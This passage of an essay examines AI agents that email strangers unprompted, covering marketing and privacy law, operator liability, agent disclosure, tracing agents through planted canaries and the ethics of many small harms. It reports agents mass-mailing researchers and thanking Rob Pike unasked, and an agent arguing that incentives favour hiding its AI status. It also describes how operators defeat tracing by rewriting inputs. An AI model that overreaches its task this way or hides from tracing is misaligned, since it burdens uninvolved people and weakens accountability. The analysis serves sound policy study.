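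Emailing a researcher at her published address with a polite question about her work would probably pass this test. But each operator weighs only its own use of the data, so the test doesn't easily account for everyone else who writes to the same person. The necessity requirement might limit some senders, because a company that could get its answer from five experts would struggle to justify having its agent write to five hundred.

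People also have a right to know that someone has collected their details. If the details come from a public source, the ICO says the operator must provide privacy information within a month. Under the GDPR, an operator that uses the details to contact someone must provide this information no later than the first message. The email would need to include or link to an explanation of who is responsible, why they hold the address, where it came from and what rights the recipient has. The GDPR excuses operators from giving notice when it would take disproportionate effort, but an operator would struggle to claim this for people its agent is already writing to.

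Recipients can then object to the use of their data. If the purpose is direct marketing, the operator must always stop. For other purposes, an operator relying on legitimate interests must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. These rights apply whether or not the email sells anything, so data protection law can cover emails that the marketing rules don't. ColonistOne's operator lives in England and uses the agent to market a website, so UK data protection law probably applies to the researchers' details, even though the letters weren't advertisements.

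The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activity, which would normally exempt the flat owner but not the company that supplies the assistant. It applies to organisations based outside the EU only in certain cases, mainly when they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. An American non-profit whose agent sent a thank-you note to a programmer in Berlin might fall outside it.

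### Four messages compared

The table compares four messages under these rules. It assumes that the programmer is self-employed and publishes her email address, and that the professor uses a university address that is also public.

| Message | US (CAN-SPAM) | EU and UK marketing rules | Canada and Australia | EU and UK data protection law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored sales pitch to the programmer | Allowed until she opts out | Needs consent | Allowed if relevant to her work and she has posted no refusal | Applies |
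| Agent's request for paid work from the professor | Allowed until she opts out | UK: no consent needed; EU: varies by country | Allowed if relevant to her work and she has posted no refusal | Applies |
| Research question to the professor | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Applies |
| Householder's request for quotes from forty tradespeople | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Normally exempt |

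Even the two messages that offer something for sale need express permission in only a few of these cases. In the UK, PECR's consent requirement depends on who holds the account. Universities are generally corporate bodies, so an agent may email the professor an offer of paid work without consent, even though she has to read it. She still has an absolute right to object under data protection law because her address identifies her.

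Almost none of these rules apply to the householder's request. CASL explicitly exempts enquiries to a business about what it sells, and the other marketing rules cover people who are selling or promoting something. None of these laws limits how many businesses a customer may ask.

### Mail that sells nothing

None of the marketing laws above would require consent to send a million people emails like AI Village's thank-you note to Rob Pike or ColonistOne's letters to researchers, because these weren't advertisements. CAN-SPAM also wouldn't require an opt-out or a truthful subject line.

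The gap is narrower in the UK because its definition of marketing goes beyond commerce. According to the ICO, marketing includes "the promotion of aims and ideals", so a campaign group whose agent emails individuals to ask for support generally needs their consent. Since February 2026, charities have been able to email people without consent if those people have supported them or shown interest in their work and had a chance to refuse. Australia, by contrast, exempts many messages from charities and political parties. Neither country's marketing rules cover a sincere research question.

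US law limits its consent rules to commercial email mainly because of free speech. Courts allow more regulation of advertising than of political, religious or personal speech. Congress declared a "substantial government interest" in regulating commercial email, a phrase similar to the test courts apply to restrictions on advertising. A law that covered all unsolicited email would face a stricter test. In 2008 Virginia's supreme court struck down a state law against bulk email with false routing information because it also covered anonymous political and religious messages, even though the man challenging it had sent commercial spam.

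An email that no human decided to send may not deserve this protection. Nobody at AI Village, for example, had anything in particular to tell Rob Pike. But most agents write for someone who has something to say, and removing protection from every letter written with software would affect people who need help with writing. A court would also have to consider that some recipients, such as journalists who depend on tips, have an interest in hearing from strangers.

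An opt-in rule for all email would forbid most first contact, because a stranger can't ask for permission without writing. It would stop a patient from asking a specialist a question, or a student from writing to a professor. Requiring a postal address on every email would make a whistleblower reveal where they live. Enforcement could also be harder, because a commercial sender usually has a product and a way to take payment, which help officials find it, while a sender who isn't selling anything may leave much less to trace.

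Older law gave recipients little help with non-commercial email, even when it was sent in bulk. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six emails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff, and removed people from his list when they asked. Intel argued that this was trespass on its computers, citing the time employees had spent on the messages. In 2003 California's supreme court rejected the claim by four votes to three, because the emails had neither damaged the computers nor impaired how they worked. The majority held that lost staff time was not an injury to Intel's property.

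A legal duty to stop writing to anyone who asks, as Hamidi did, would be easier to defend than an opt-in rule. It would apply whatever the subject, but anyone could still write once. US law has a partial precedent in paper mail. In 1970 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a mailer to stop sending them advertisements they considered sexually provocative, and left that judgment entirely to the householder. The case concerned advertisements, so it doesn't settle whether Congress could give recipients the same power over every kind of email. But the Court did reject the idea that a sender has a right to press even good ideas on an unwilling recipient.

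A legal duty to stop writing to anyone who asks would mainly help people like the *Wired* writer who got ten follow-ups from one agent. It would do much less about agents that write to each person once. ColonistOne says it already stops when asked, so the duty would probably have prevented few, if any, of its 2,150 emails.

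## Who answers for a message, and what it must disclose

Suppose an illustrator tells an AI agent to find her more commissions. She rents the agent from a small company, the operator, which runs it on a platform that supplies a mailbox and a search tool. A separate developer supplies the language model. The agent emails an advertisement to 200 art directors, with no postal address and no way to opt out. The illustrator didn't know it would send email, nobody at the operator or the platform picked the recipients, and the model developer's staff never saw the text. The emails break US law, but all of them can say they didn't send them.

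### Commercial email

The CAN-SPAM Act puts most of its duties on anyone who "initiates" a commercial email. The United States Code's chapter *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022) defines initiating as originating or transmitting the message, or "procuring" it by intentionally paying or inducing another person to initiate it on one's behalf. "Routine conveyance" doesn't count as initiating, and several people can initiate the same email.

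The operator is the easiest to hold responsible, because it ran the software that wrote and sent the advertisement. The case against the illustrator is weaker, because she paid for help finding work, and procuring requires that she intended somebody to send emails for her. That intention would be easier to show if she had seen the first batch and let the agent carry on.

The platform would say that it only conveyed the mail, but the Act defines routine conveyance as the automatic handling of a message for which "another person has identified the recipients", and here software identified them. Under a literal reading, even an ordinary mail host would lose its protection whenever an agent chose the addresses. A court would probably avoid that result by treating the agent's choices as the operator's own.

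The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.* (2016) suggests that a platform that does more than carry a message can count as having initiated it. Power, a social networking site, offered $100 to the first 100 people who each brought in 100 friends. When a user clicked "Yes, I do!", Power created an event on the user's Facebook account, and Facebook's system automatically emailed invitations to the user's friends. More than 60,000 of these emails went out. The court held that the users, Power and Facebook had all initiated them. The users had consented, and Facebook had gone beyond routine conveyance by designing the form email.

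No Facebook employee chose to send those emails, and Facebook was trying to stop the campaign. If Facebook still counts as having initiated them, iLands would struggle to argue that it merely carried its agents' pitches, since it gave the agents a budget, a mailbox and a reason to look for customers. A model developer is less directly involved, because it supplies words, as Facebook did, but someone else's system sends them. The precedent is imperfect because the court was deciding whether the "From" line was misleading, and counting Facebook as an initiator helped Power win that point.

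The Act also has a gap that matters more when agents send the emails. The opt-out applies to mail from the "sender", meaning someone who initiates the email and whose product it advertises. If the illustrator didn't initiate the emails, and the operator isn't advertising anything of its own in them, then nobody is the sender and the art directors have nobody to opt out from. A court would have good reason to avoid this result too, most simply by finding that the illustrator had procured the emails after all.

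### Calls made for someone else

The law on calls has dealt for longer with companies that leave the selling to others. Philip Charvat complained of 30 calls advertising EchoStar's satellite television, 27 of them prerecorded. EchoStar replied that independent retailers had made the calls. The dispute led to the FCC's *Declaratory Ruling* (2013). Under the ruling, a person initiates a call by taking the steps necessary to physically place it, not merely by having some role in the chain of events that leads to it.

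A company can be liable under ordinary agency law for a call someone else placed. This can happen if the caller acted on the company's behalf and under its control, if the company made it look as if the caller had its authority, or if the company later ratified the call, for example by accepting the benefits.

When the flat owner's agent phones forty plumbers, liability depends largely on who runs the agent. If an assistant company's system places the calls, the company initiates them and is the obvious party to sue for the $20,000 in damages. The flat owner would be liable only through agency law. If he runs the agent himself, on his own phone line, he is probably the caller.

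Under the test of control, a principal who gives an agent one vague sentence may be safer from liability than one who carefully says whom to contact and when, even though vague goals led to the unwanted emails in AI Village. A federal court in Ohio dismissed Charvat's claims because the retailers alone decided how to sell and whom to call. The FCC likewise suggests that a seller might be directly liable if it gave "specific and comprehensive instructions" about a call's timing and manner.

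Ratification limits this advantage. EchoStar's successor, DISH, accepted during the FCC's proceedings that a seller could be liable if it knew a retailer was repeatedly breaking the rules and took no reasonable steps to stop it. Jack Parnell knew that ColonistOne was emailing researchers and let it continue, so by that standard he would have found it hard to deny responsibility for the messages if they had been illegal sales calls.

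Courts don't have to follow the FCC here. Kelley Drye's *DC Circuit Court holds that FCC Guidance on Agency Law in TCPA* reports that a federal appeals court dismissed DISH's challenge to the FCC's ruling in January 2014 and treated the part on agency law as non-binding guidance. But the FCC relied on cases such as *Meyer v. Holley*, in which the Supreme Court applied ordinary agency principles to a housing law, so a court could reach the same result without relying on the FCC's ruling.

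### Is "no human instructed it" a defence?

An operator probably can't escape liability by arguing that an AI agent acted for its own purposes, as an employer sometimes can with an employee. The definition of agency that the FCC quotes describes a relationship between one person and another, and software isn't a person. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, an AI agent has no authority to exceed, and its actions count as its user's own.

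The operator chose to give the software a mailbox and could have required approval before each send, whereas the recipient could do nothing to prevent the messages. This is true even if the operator honestly had no idea that the software would write to strangers, which an instrument doesn't normally decide to do. The iLands founder's statement that no human orchestrated the emails therefore doesn't settle who is responsible for them.

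In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline suggested that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions after it gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay. The decision came from a small-claims body and concerned a customer who had started the conversation, so it is only a limited guide to unsolicited email.

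The lack of an instruction matters where liability depends on what somebody knew. Under the United States Code, a misleading subject line is unlawful only if the person who initiated the email knew, or should have realised from the circumstances, that it would probably mislead. An operator who never saw the subject line can argue that this condition wasn't met. Leaving out the postal address or the opt-out is unlawful regardless of what the initiator knew. For calls, ignorance might keep the damages at $500 each instead of $1,500, but it doesn't remove liability.

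Under the do-not-call rules, a seller can escape liability for a call made in error if it has written compliance procedures and trains its staff to follow them. An operator who could show a working suppression list and a record of testing would be in a similar position. That would be a more persuasive defence than saying nobody was monitoring the agent.

### What a recipient may need to know

A recipient may want to know that the sender is an AI, whom it is acting for, and how to reach someone who can stop it. Messages often include only the first. An iLands agent called Christopher emailed Kgomo on 8 September 2026 with criticism of his publishing tool and an offer of a paid memo. The agent said that it was an AI and named the platform, but Kgomo still didn't know who would take responsibility if he replied.

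Even a mention of human oversight can be misleading. Another agent, Sam Ellis, wrote as a journalist to the researcher Toby Ord and said that a human reviewed its publication decisions. Kgomo points out that this doesn't mean a human had approved the email. A reply address may not help much either if only the agent reads it. The professor who complained to ColonistOne's operator then got an email from the agent itself.

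Disclosure laws mostly concern the first of these needs. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems meant to interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. People must be told this by the first interaction. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, the duty applies from 2 August 2026. It doesn't require the message to name the principal.

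A California law in effect since 2019 bans using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A clear disclosure is enough to comply. But the law defines "online" in terms of public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover private email. In Utah, a business that uses generative AI with consumers generally has to disclose it when a consumer clearly asks. Someone who receives unsolicited emails would have to reply to each one to use that right.

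The AI label is also arguably the least important of the three, because knowing that an AI wrote a letter doesn't tell the reader who answers for it or where to complain. *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* (2026) describes executives' offices where staff answered letters under the executive's name, without a disclaimer and sometimes without the executive seeing the letters. This was acceptable because the executive set the direction and the staff answered for what they sent.

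### Proof of delegation

A sender can type any name at the bottom of an email, so Kgomo proposes that proof of delegation should accompany the message. The proof would identify the sender as an agent and include who authorised it, what they allowed it to do, and a contact who could stop it or take responsibility. He compares this to a stamp on the email that people could trace back to a human.

Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which an agent logs in with its user's credentials and every record shows the user as having acted. Some ways to tell the two apart already exist. A standard published in 2020 allows a login token to identify both the person who delegated the task and the software carrying it out, but few agents use it. e2a, a mail relay for agents, adds signed headers to the emails it delivers. These identify the sender as a human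 or an agent and, if the two are linked, give an identifier for each. The headers reach software that collects its mail through e2a, so they wouldn't help a professor who uses an ordinary inbox.

*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes how a public service could check such evidence. The service would verify the operator's digital signature, confirm that the person's permission covers the requested action and hasn't expired, and then apply its own limits. It would refuse unsigned agents. That rule is harder to apply to email, because hardly any human correspondents would have a signature either, so rejecting unsigned mail would block them too.

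No standard way for AI agents to identify themselves has been widely adopted, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*. Amazon asks shopping agents to include a short piece of identifying text in their web requests, which the article compares to stating one's name at an unmonitored door. A signed proof would be much harder to fake. But if an illustrator's agent emailed an art director, the proof would show only that the illustrator had authorised the agent to look for commissions. The art director couldn't tell from it whether the illustrator wanted this particular email sent, or whether 199 other people had received one.

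### Tracing an agent to its owner

If a message doesn't prove who sent it, someone has to trace it from the agent's behaviour. The recipient can't see the account behind the email, and the model developer, which has the account, can't see where the text went. Even a well-equipped victim may be unable to trace an agent alone. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in 2026, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. *Who Owns This Agent?* reports that the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

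The paper proposes planting a marker, or canary, in something the agent will read. An authorised investigator, such as a platform's abuse team, might reply to an unwanted email and include a made-up reference code. When the agent reads the reply, the code enters the model developer's logs. The investigator gives the developer the code and the time, and the developer searches for the code in sessions active around then. The investigator never sees anyone else's conversations.

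In the experiments, the search recovered every reference code the researchers had placed in a conversation. An operator who wants to hide can defeat this search by rewriting incoming text before the model sees it, so for such cases the researchers used writing patterns instead of codes. They drew up 30 patterns, secretly chose five, and had a language model rewrite one of the human's messages to fit each. A session counted as a match if the developer's software detected at least three of the five.

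This method detected 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly flagged 1.5% of the unmarked ones. Simple rephrasing lowered the detection rate to 83.1%, and it fell to 19.2% when the operator knew all 30 patterns and rewrote any that appeared. Detection held up better with nine planted patterns instead of five, and the rewriting then doubled the length of the messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would leave the agent of little use for writing to people.

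With a false match rate of 1.5%, about 150 innocent conversations would match if 10,000 were active during the search. Requiring six of nine patterns for a match would reduce that to about 20 but would find only 79% of the marked conversations. An abuse team could therefore use the matches as a list to investigate, but a match alone wouldn't justify closing an account. The test conversations were synthetic, so real ones may give different results.

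The simple codes would probably be enough for most of the outreach described so far, since few of the operators seem to have been hiding. But the codes work only if the agent reads replies and its model runs on a company's servers that keep logs, so they can't be used to trace someone who runs a model on their own computer. A search of the logs may also not identify the user directly. For example, iLands agents use commercial models, so the developer's logs might lead only to iLands, which would then have to look up the user.

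### The cost of naming the principal

Tracing keeps the principal anonymous until somebody has a reason to ask who it is. Requiring every message to name the principal would be simpler for recipients, but it would expose people who have done nothing wrong. A patient whose agent asks forty clinics about a treatment would reveal an illness to all forty. An employee whose agent asks about vacancies might not want the whole industry to know. Before agents, these people might have contacted only three carefully chosen places.

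Naming an agent's owner can also harm the owner if the agent behaves badly. Rob Pike's complaint about AI Village drew a large and angry reaction, which an organisation can absorb more easily than a private person who set up an agent in their spare time. Without proof of delegation, an agent could also name someone who had nothing to do with it, and that person could be blamed.

Recipients often don't need the operator's name. To stop the emails, they need a contact who can identify the agent and switch it off. A platform could provide that contact, along with a reference number in place of the operator's name, much like the identifiers in e2a's headers. For commercial email, the United States Code accepts a "From" line that accurately identifies any person who initiated the message, so the platform's name would be enough if the platform counts as an initiator.

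The name matters more when the agent wants something that the recipient can't easily take back. A reference number wouldn't have reassured Adrian Barnett, who refused an agent's request for data partly because he couldn't tell where the data would end up. A plumber quoting for a leaking tap doesn't need the name until there is a job to do. It seems fair to let agents make simple enquiries under a reference number, and to expect a verified name before they ask for sensitive data or money. In both cases the platform would have to know who its users are, which creates a privacy risk if it leaks or sells the list.

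### The incentive to conceal

None of this reduces the number of messages. By its own account, ColonistOne identified itself as an AI in every letter, and it still sent 2,150 emails. A label can save recipients time if they filter labelled mail or delete it at a glance, but that gives senders a reason to leave the label off. Suppose a $25 offer, nearly all of it profit, sells to one recipient in 100 without a label and one in 200 with it. The label then costs the sender about 12 cents per email, three times the cost of writing one with the phishing tool.

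The agent that wrote to Schneier about its attempts to turn $4.75 into $10 made a similar complaint. It said that it declared itself an AI in everything it posted, but websites refused it exactly as they would refuse a program that didn't, so "every incentive in that design points toward concealment". Nobody has verified its account. Schneier thought the email read like AI but conceded that a human might have written it, and the reasoning is sound either way.

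A second email to Schneier describes a similar trap. Of 257 servers on the discussion network Lemmy that required an application to join, eight had an instruction for bots in the form. On the largest of the eight, the instruction was to ignore the other questions and answer a sum. This catches an agent that follows the instruction, but one built to deceive can ignore it and pass as a person.

Website owners are entitled to refuse all bots, and many have good reason to. But owners who want agents to be honest about what they are need to treat honest agents better than dishonest ones. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, which didn't identify itself. That encourages disclosure only if Amazon lets in agents that do identify themselves. An email provider could put labelled messages from agents in a separate folder, which recipients might check once a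 week, and suspend senders it caught omitting the label. Senders who used the label would then reach fewer people than those who omitted it undetected, but more than those who were caught.

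## What an agent owes a stranger it contacts

The AI Village agent that thanked Rob Pike on Christmas Day probably broke no marketing law, and the flat owner's agent may lawfully email forty plumbers about a leaking tap. Either could still be treating people badly. Philosophers disagree about whether software can have duties, but the people who build and use it certainly can. An agent's duties can therefore be understood as those people's duty to make it behave towards strangers as they themselves would have to.

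### What a principal can delegate

A principal can't give an agent a permission that the principal doesn't have. The flat owner can let an agent spend his money or read his diary, because both are his, but he can't authorize it to use up a plumber's afternoon. Similarly, under property law, someone who buys a stolen bicycle usually doesn't own it, because the thief had no ownership to sell. If it would be wrong for the flat owner to send a batch of letters himself, it is just as wrong to have an agent send them.

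That leaves open what the flat owner may do himself. Nearly everyone accepts that a person may write one polite letter to a stranger, so he may do so and can pass that permission on to his agent. A defender of mass outreach could then argue that sending a thousand strangers one polite letter each only repeats a permissible act.

Whether an act is permissible can depend on how often the same person does it. A lost driver may ring a stranger's doorbell to ask for directions. If he rings a thousand doorbells to compare the answers, he disturbs each household only once, but after the first few he no longer needs directions. Writing to a stranger is permitted on a similar assumption, that the writer needs something from that particular reader. People also came to accept such letters at a time when they could expect to get few of them, and they never agreed to receive more.

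Some large mailings are justified despite this objection. A patient with a rare disease might have to write to a hundred specialists before finding one who has seen a case like hers. The number of letters alone therefore doesn't determine whether a mailing is justified. The sender has to weigh the need against the harm, which is difficult when the harm to each reader is so small.

### Small harms to many people

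The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people even if those effects are tiny. On this view, a sender can do harm even if each reader loses only a minute or two.

In one of his examples, many wounded men lie in a desert, desperate for water. An equal number of helpers each have a pint, which they can pour into a cart that will take the water to the men to share equally. Each pint gives each man only one more drop, so if tiny effects don't count, no helper has any reason to pour. In another example, many torturers each press a button that increases the pain of many victims by an amount too small to notice, and together they inflict agony.

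Parfit originally gave two reasons why the torturers act wrongly. Each adds a little pain for many people, which comes to a lot in total, and each belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, Parfit withdrew the appeal to groups and concluded that the effects of single acts are enough to explain the wrong. He imagines a torturer's nephew who presses the button while the torturers are on holiday, after a flash of lightning has half-primed the machines. The nephew's press hurts the victims exactly as much as it would on a working day, so Parfit thinks the moral objection to it is the same.

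The same reasoning applies to an inbox. A plumber who has already read 39 messages today loses two more minutes to the fortieth, whether the others came from agents, people or newsletters. The fortieth sender is responsible for those two minutes regardless of the other 39 messages, but not for the time those took. Each sender is responsible for all the time its own campaign takes from recipients, such as the 72 hours that ColonistOne's emails would have taken at two minutes each.

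Letters are an easier case than torture buttons. It is doubtful whether pain can get worse without anyone noticing, and if it can't, the nephew may have done nothing wrong. Parfit notes that this doubt doesn't arise when a harm is merely trivial, as when commuters each waste a little of the others' time. *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (McMahan, 2021) similarly considers people who do a small but perceptible harm to each of many victims. A letter that takes two minutes to read does that kind of harm, because the reader notices it.

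Nearly every unsolicited letter has some expected harm under Parfit's rule for uncertainty, which is to multiply each possible effect by its probability. A sender usually can't tell whether a professor already deletes every stranger's email unread, and the next letter could be the one that makes her start. If she already does, one more letter may do almost no harm, just as a helper in Parfit's desert example has no reason to add a pint of water to a cart that is already full. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, observes that Parfit's case against looking only at single acts relied mainly on harms that would have happened whatever any one person did.

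People can also deny that small losses add up. On this view, no number of lost minutes matters as much as one person's loss of a year. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012), a philosophy blog post, sets out Parfit's reply. Suppose a community of just over a million people can either give one member an extra year of life, which is about half a million minutes, or give everyone else one extra minute. Choosing the year looks right. But if the community makes that choice once for each member, everyone gains half a million minutes and gives up a million, so everyone ends up a year worse off than if the community had chosen the minutes each time.

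Agents' letters can leave everyone worse off even when each campaign benefits its sender. Suppose that 1,000 people each have an agent write to the other 999, that each letter takes a minute to read, and that each campaign brings the sender a benefit worth ten hours of their time. Each person then spends more than sixteen and a half hours reading letters in exchange for a benefit worth ten.

Parfit's reply is weaker in the case of the patient with a rare disease. If a hundred specialists spend two minutes each on her letter, the total is a little over three hours, and few other people will ever need to send one like it. The reply is much stronger in the case of the cheaper tap repair, because millions of people could use an agent for that kind of errand every week.

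### If every agent did the same

A common moral test is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Imagine a town with 10,000 households and 40 plumbers, where each household needs a plumber once a year. If every household asks three plumbers, each plumber gets about three enquiries per working day. If every household's agent asks all 40, each plumber gets about 40 per working day, which take 80 minutes at two minutes each. In both cases, the average plumber gets one job per working day.

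Plumbers who lost 80 minutes a day to enquiries would probably stop reading them, and then asking all forty would be pointless. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about borrowing money on a false promise to repay it. The lie works only because lenders usually believe such promises, and if everyone lied, nobody would lend. An agent that asks every plumber in town likewise depends on other customers asking only a few.

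The result of the test depends on how the sender describes the act. "Ask every plumber when my tap leaks" fails, while "ask every plumber when water is pouring through my ceiling" probably passes, because such floods are less common and the need is greater. A dishonest sender could add details until the description applied to nobody else. To prevent this, the description should include only the reasons the principal really acts on.

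Parfit has a different objection, that ignoring what other people will in fact do can be disastrous. Suppose you and I each choose between two acts, A and B. The outcome is best if we both choose B, second-best if we both choose A, and bad if we choose differently. If I know you will choose A, I make things worse by choosing B on the grounds that everyone should.

Limiting unsolicited outreach usually does some good even if nobody else does it. If one flat owner asks three plumbers while everyone else asks forty, he still saves 37 plumbers two minutes each. He may pay slightly more for the repair than his neighbours do, which is a reason to have common limits as well as individual restraint.

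### What publishing an address permits

People who publish an address invite some contact, though they rarely write down how much. A plumber's contact page is for customers, and a professor's staff page is mostly for students, colleagues and people interested in her research. A sender has to infer what contact is acceptable from why the address is public, who the owner expected to use it, and for what.

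Rob Pike's address, which the agent took from a code change, fails on all three. In the notes Willison published, the agent recorded that it had "verified" the address, meaning that it was Pike's. It also checked that the email had gone out by confirming that the count of sent messages had risen from 58 to 59. It never asked in those notes whether Pike had offered the address to strangers.

A relevant subject doesn't settle what an agent owes the recipient either. Kgomo distinguishes between whether a message is relevant, whether the recipient invited it, and whether the sender respects a refusal. ColonistOne's letters were about the recipients' own research, the subject a professor publishes her address to discuss. But ColonistOne's job was to market a website, and a professor who had known that might not have given it twenty minutes.

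Someone who publishes contact details implicitly invites enquiries, but only at about the volume they expect. A plumber who put her email address online ten years ago expected customers who would each contact a few firms. She probably doesn't mind whether a person or a program writes an enquiry, but she might not have published the address if she had expected forty enquiries a day. If she now takes it down, customers who would have contacted only one plumber lose it too.

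### The Princeton-Radboud study

In 2021, Teixeira, Mayer and Acar, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University, encountered the limits of this kind of invitation. They were studying how websites handle requests under the GDPR and California's privacy law, which let people ask what data an organisation holds about them. Their software took websites from a list of popular sites and from datasets of companies that track users. It searched each site for the right address and estimated how likely the address was to be correct.

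The software sent nothing when its confidence was low. At higher confidence, it sent a request for information that described the study. At the highest confidence, it sent one or several emails that simulated enquiries from ordinary users. The researchers compared this to sending secret shoppers into a store, because website operators who know they are part of a study may treat the sender differently from everyone else.

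Princeton University (2021) sent one of the open emails on 14 December. It explained that the website listed the address as a contact. The simulated enquiries caused more trouble. MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that they didn't mention Princeton or research and asked for a response within 45 days. Some recipients worried about regulators or a lawsuit, and Domain Name Wire reports that many site owners took the emails as a veiled threat.

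Two minutes of reading time is a poor estimate of the burden such an email imposes. A recipient who expects a lawsuit may pay a lawyer to read it. At $300 an hour, one hour of advice costs as much as the time spent reading 300 ordinary emails, valued at a dollar each. Some people who run small sites may have written a policy just so they could reply.

The study may also have harmed people who had nothing to do with it. A participant on a mailing list for people who run mail servers told the researchers that they had abused a mechanism created by the privacy laws. Mitchell (2021), a lawyer who says she wrote part of the CAN-SPAM Act, replied to him. In *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya warned that the study might have made it harder for people to exercise their rights, presumably because websites would be more suspicious of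 real requests.

The researchers had asked Princeton's ethics board about the study beforehand. The board decided it wasn't research on human subjects, because it concerned websites' policies and didn't ask for personal information. That may be correct under the board's definition, but people still had to read the emails and decide what to do about them. Like most laws on email, the definition wasn't designed to protect recipients' time.

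The researchers stopped sending on 15 December and soon made the halt permanent. Mayer, the senior researcher, read every complaint, apologised and wrote that "the responsibility is mine". He didn't blame the software that had chosen the addresses. iLands, by contrast, stressed in its apology that no human had orchestrated its agents' emails.

Mayer also wanted to tell recipients that they could ignore the earlier email, which meant sending another round of unsolicited mail. He said he would do this only if experts in running email systems agreed, and the team then sent the messages. By 31 December the team had deleted all the responses, so recipients had spent their time on research that produced no results. Mayer also promised to write a case study of the mistakes and teach it.

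The researchers had a serious purpose and a reasonable argument for the disguise. They also limited the pressure in some ways, such as by not sending reminders to websites that hadn't replied. But they seem to have misjudged how a legal question with a deadline would look to someone who didn't know it was research. An AI agent can easily make the same mistake, because its principal knows the purpose of the message and the recipient doesn't.

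### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes people whose instructions Claude should follow from people whose interests it should consider. A plumber contacted by a Claude agent on someone else's behalf can't give the agent orders, but it should still take her interests into account. If it negotiates a price with her, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate without representing her side. The company compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others.

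Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in an email as information, not commands, which protects users from a stranger who replies, "Send me your client's bank details." But this makes refusals slightly awkward, because "don't write to me again" is also an instruction from a stranger. Claude should presumably stop, because carrying on would be inconsiderate, even though the recipient has no authority over it. A poorly designed agent might obey both requests or ignore both.

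Anthropic generally holds Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody told it to take. In its example, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted is more to blame than one who does so on the client's instructions. By that standard, an agent with a goal as vague as "do random acts of kindness" should be more careful about emailing strangers than one whose user has named the recipient, even though a vague instruction may protect the principal under the law on calls.

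Anthropic also asks Claude to consider how many people a harm affects and whether they consented, which both count against mass outreach. But it doesn't want Claude to check in more than necessary on simple tasks or to assume that being unhelpful is safe, and an agent could reasonably decide that sending forty short enquiries is a simple task. ColonistOne ran on a Claude Opus model throughout the summer of 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always behave as described, so the document is good evidence of what the company wants but weaker evidence of how Claude will treat recipients.

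OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who wants ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, when the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family, and has to tell the user that it failed. In another example, it writes to a user's colleagues to change a restaurant and mentions only dietary restrictions, because the user told it about her pregnancy in private. So OpenAI's models should be honest with the people they write to, but don't have to tell those people everything.

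According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the new version also directs models to follow relevant social norms, which presumably include norms about bothering strangers. Another change could leave recipients less protected. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that users can now explicitly override the rule on controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change. He regrets this, though he consulted an AI model whose answer was that the change made no practical difference.

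The side effects of outreach fall mostly on recipients, so the user isn't the best person to waive the rule. The document still directs models to minimise harm, which should rule out anything serious, but a model might not count two lost minutes as harm. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI also says its models don't yet fully follow the new version.

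*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. On this view, an assistant that disproportionately favours its user over society is misaligned, even if the user is delighted with it. Society includes people who never chose to use the assistant. This describes the problem with mass outreach well, because agents could satisfy every user and still be a nuisance to everyone else.

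### The case for writing to strangers

A ban on unsolicited letters would hurt people without connections most. A student at a famous university can ask her supervisor to introduce her to a specialist, while a student elsewhere has to write without an introduction. An agent can help the second student find the right person and write a clear letter in a foreign language. If recipients accepted only mail from people they knew, they would mostly hear from people who already have connections.

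Recipients can also benefit from automated mail sent at large scale. Utz, Michels and colleagues sent automated emails about privacy problems to 115,000 websites, and also told some owners that their code repositories might be leaking sensitive information. The emails had a significant effect on whether the problems got fixed. Both this team and the Princeton-Radboud team used software to send websites unsolicited emails about privacy law. But this team told owners something useful about their own sites, while the Princeton-Radboud team asked for answers and sometimes hid who was asking. The size of a campaign therefore matters less than what it asks of recipients and what it offers them.

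The argument about outsiders also supports some restraint. When recipients get more letters from strangers than they can read, they rely on names they recognise and introductions from friends. They still answer the student with a famous supervisor, but not the one who writes without a connection. Unlimited outreach would probably shut that second student out too, though more slowly than a strict ban.

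### The duties that remain

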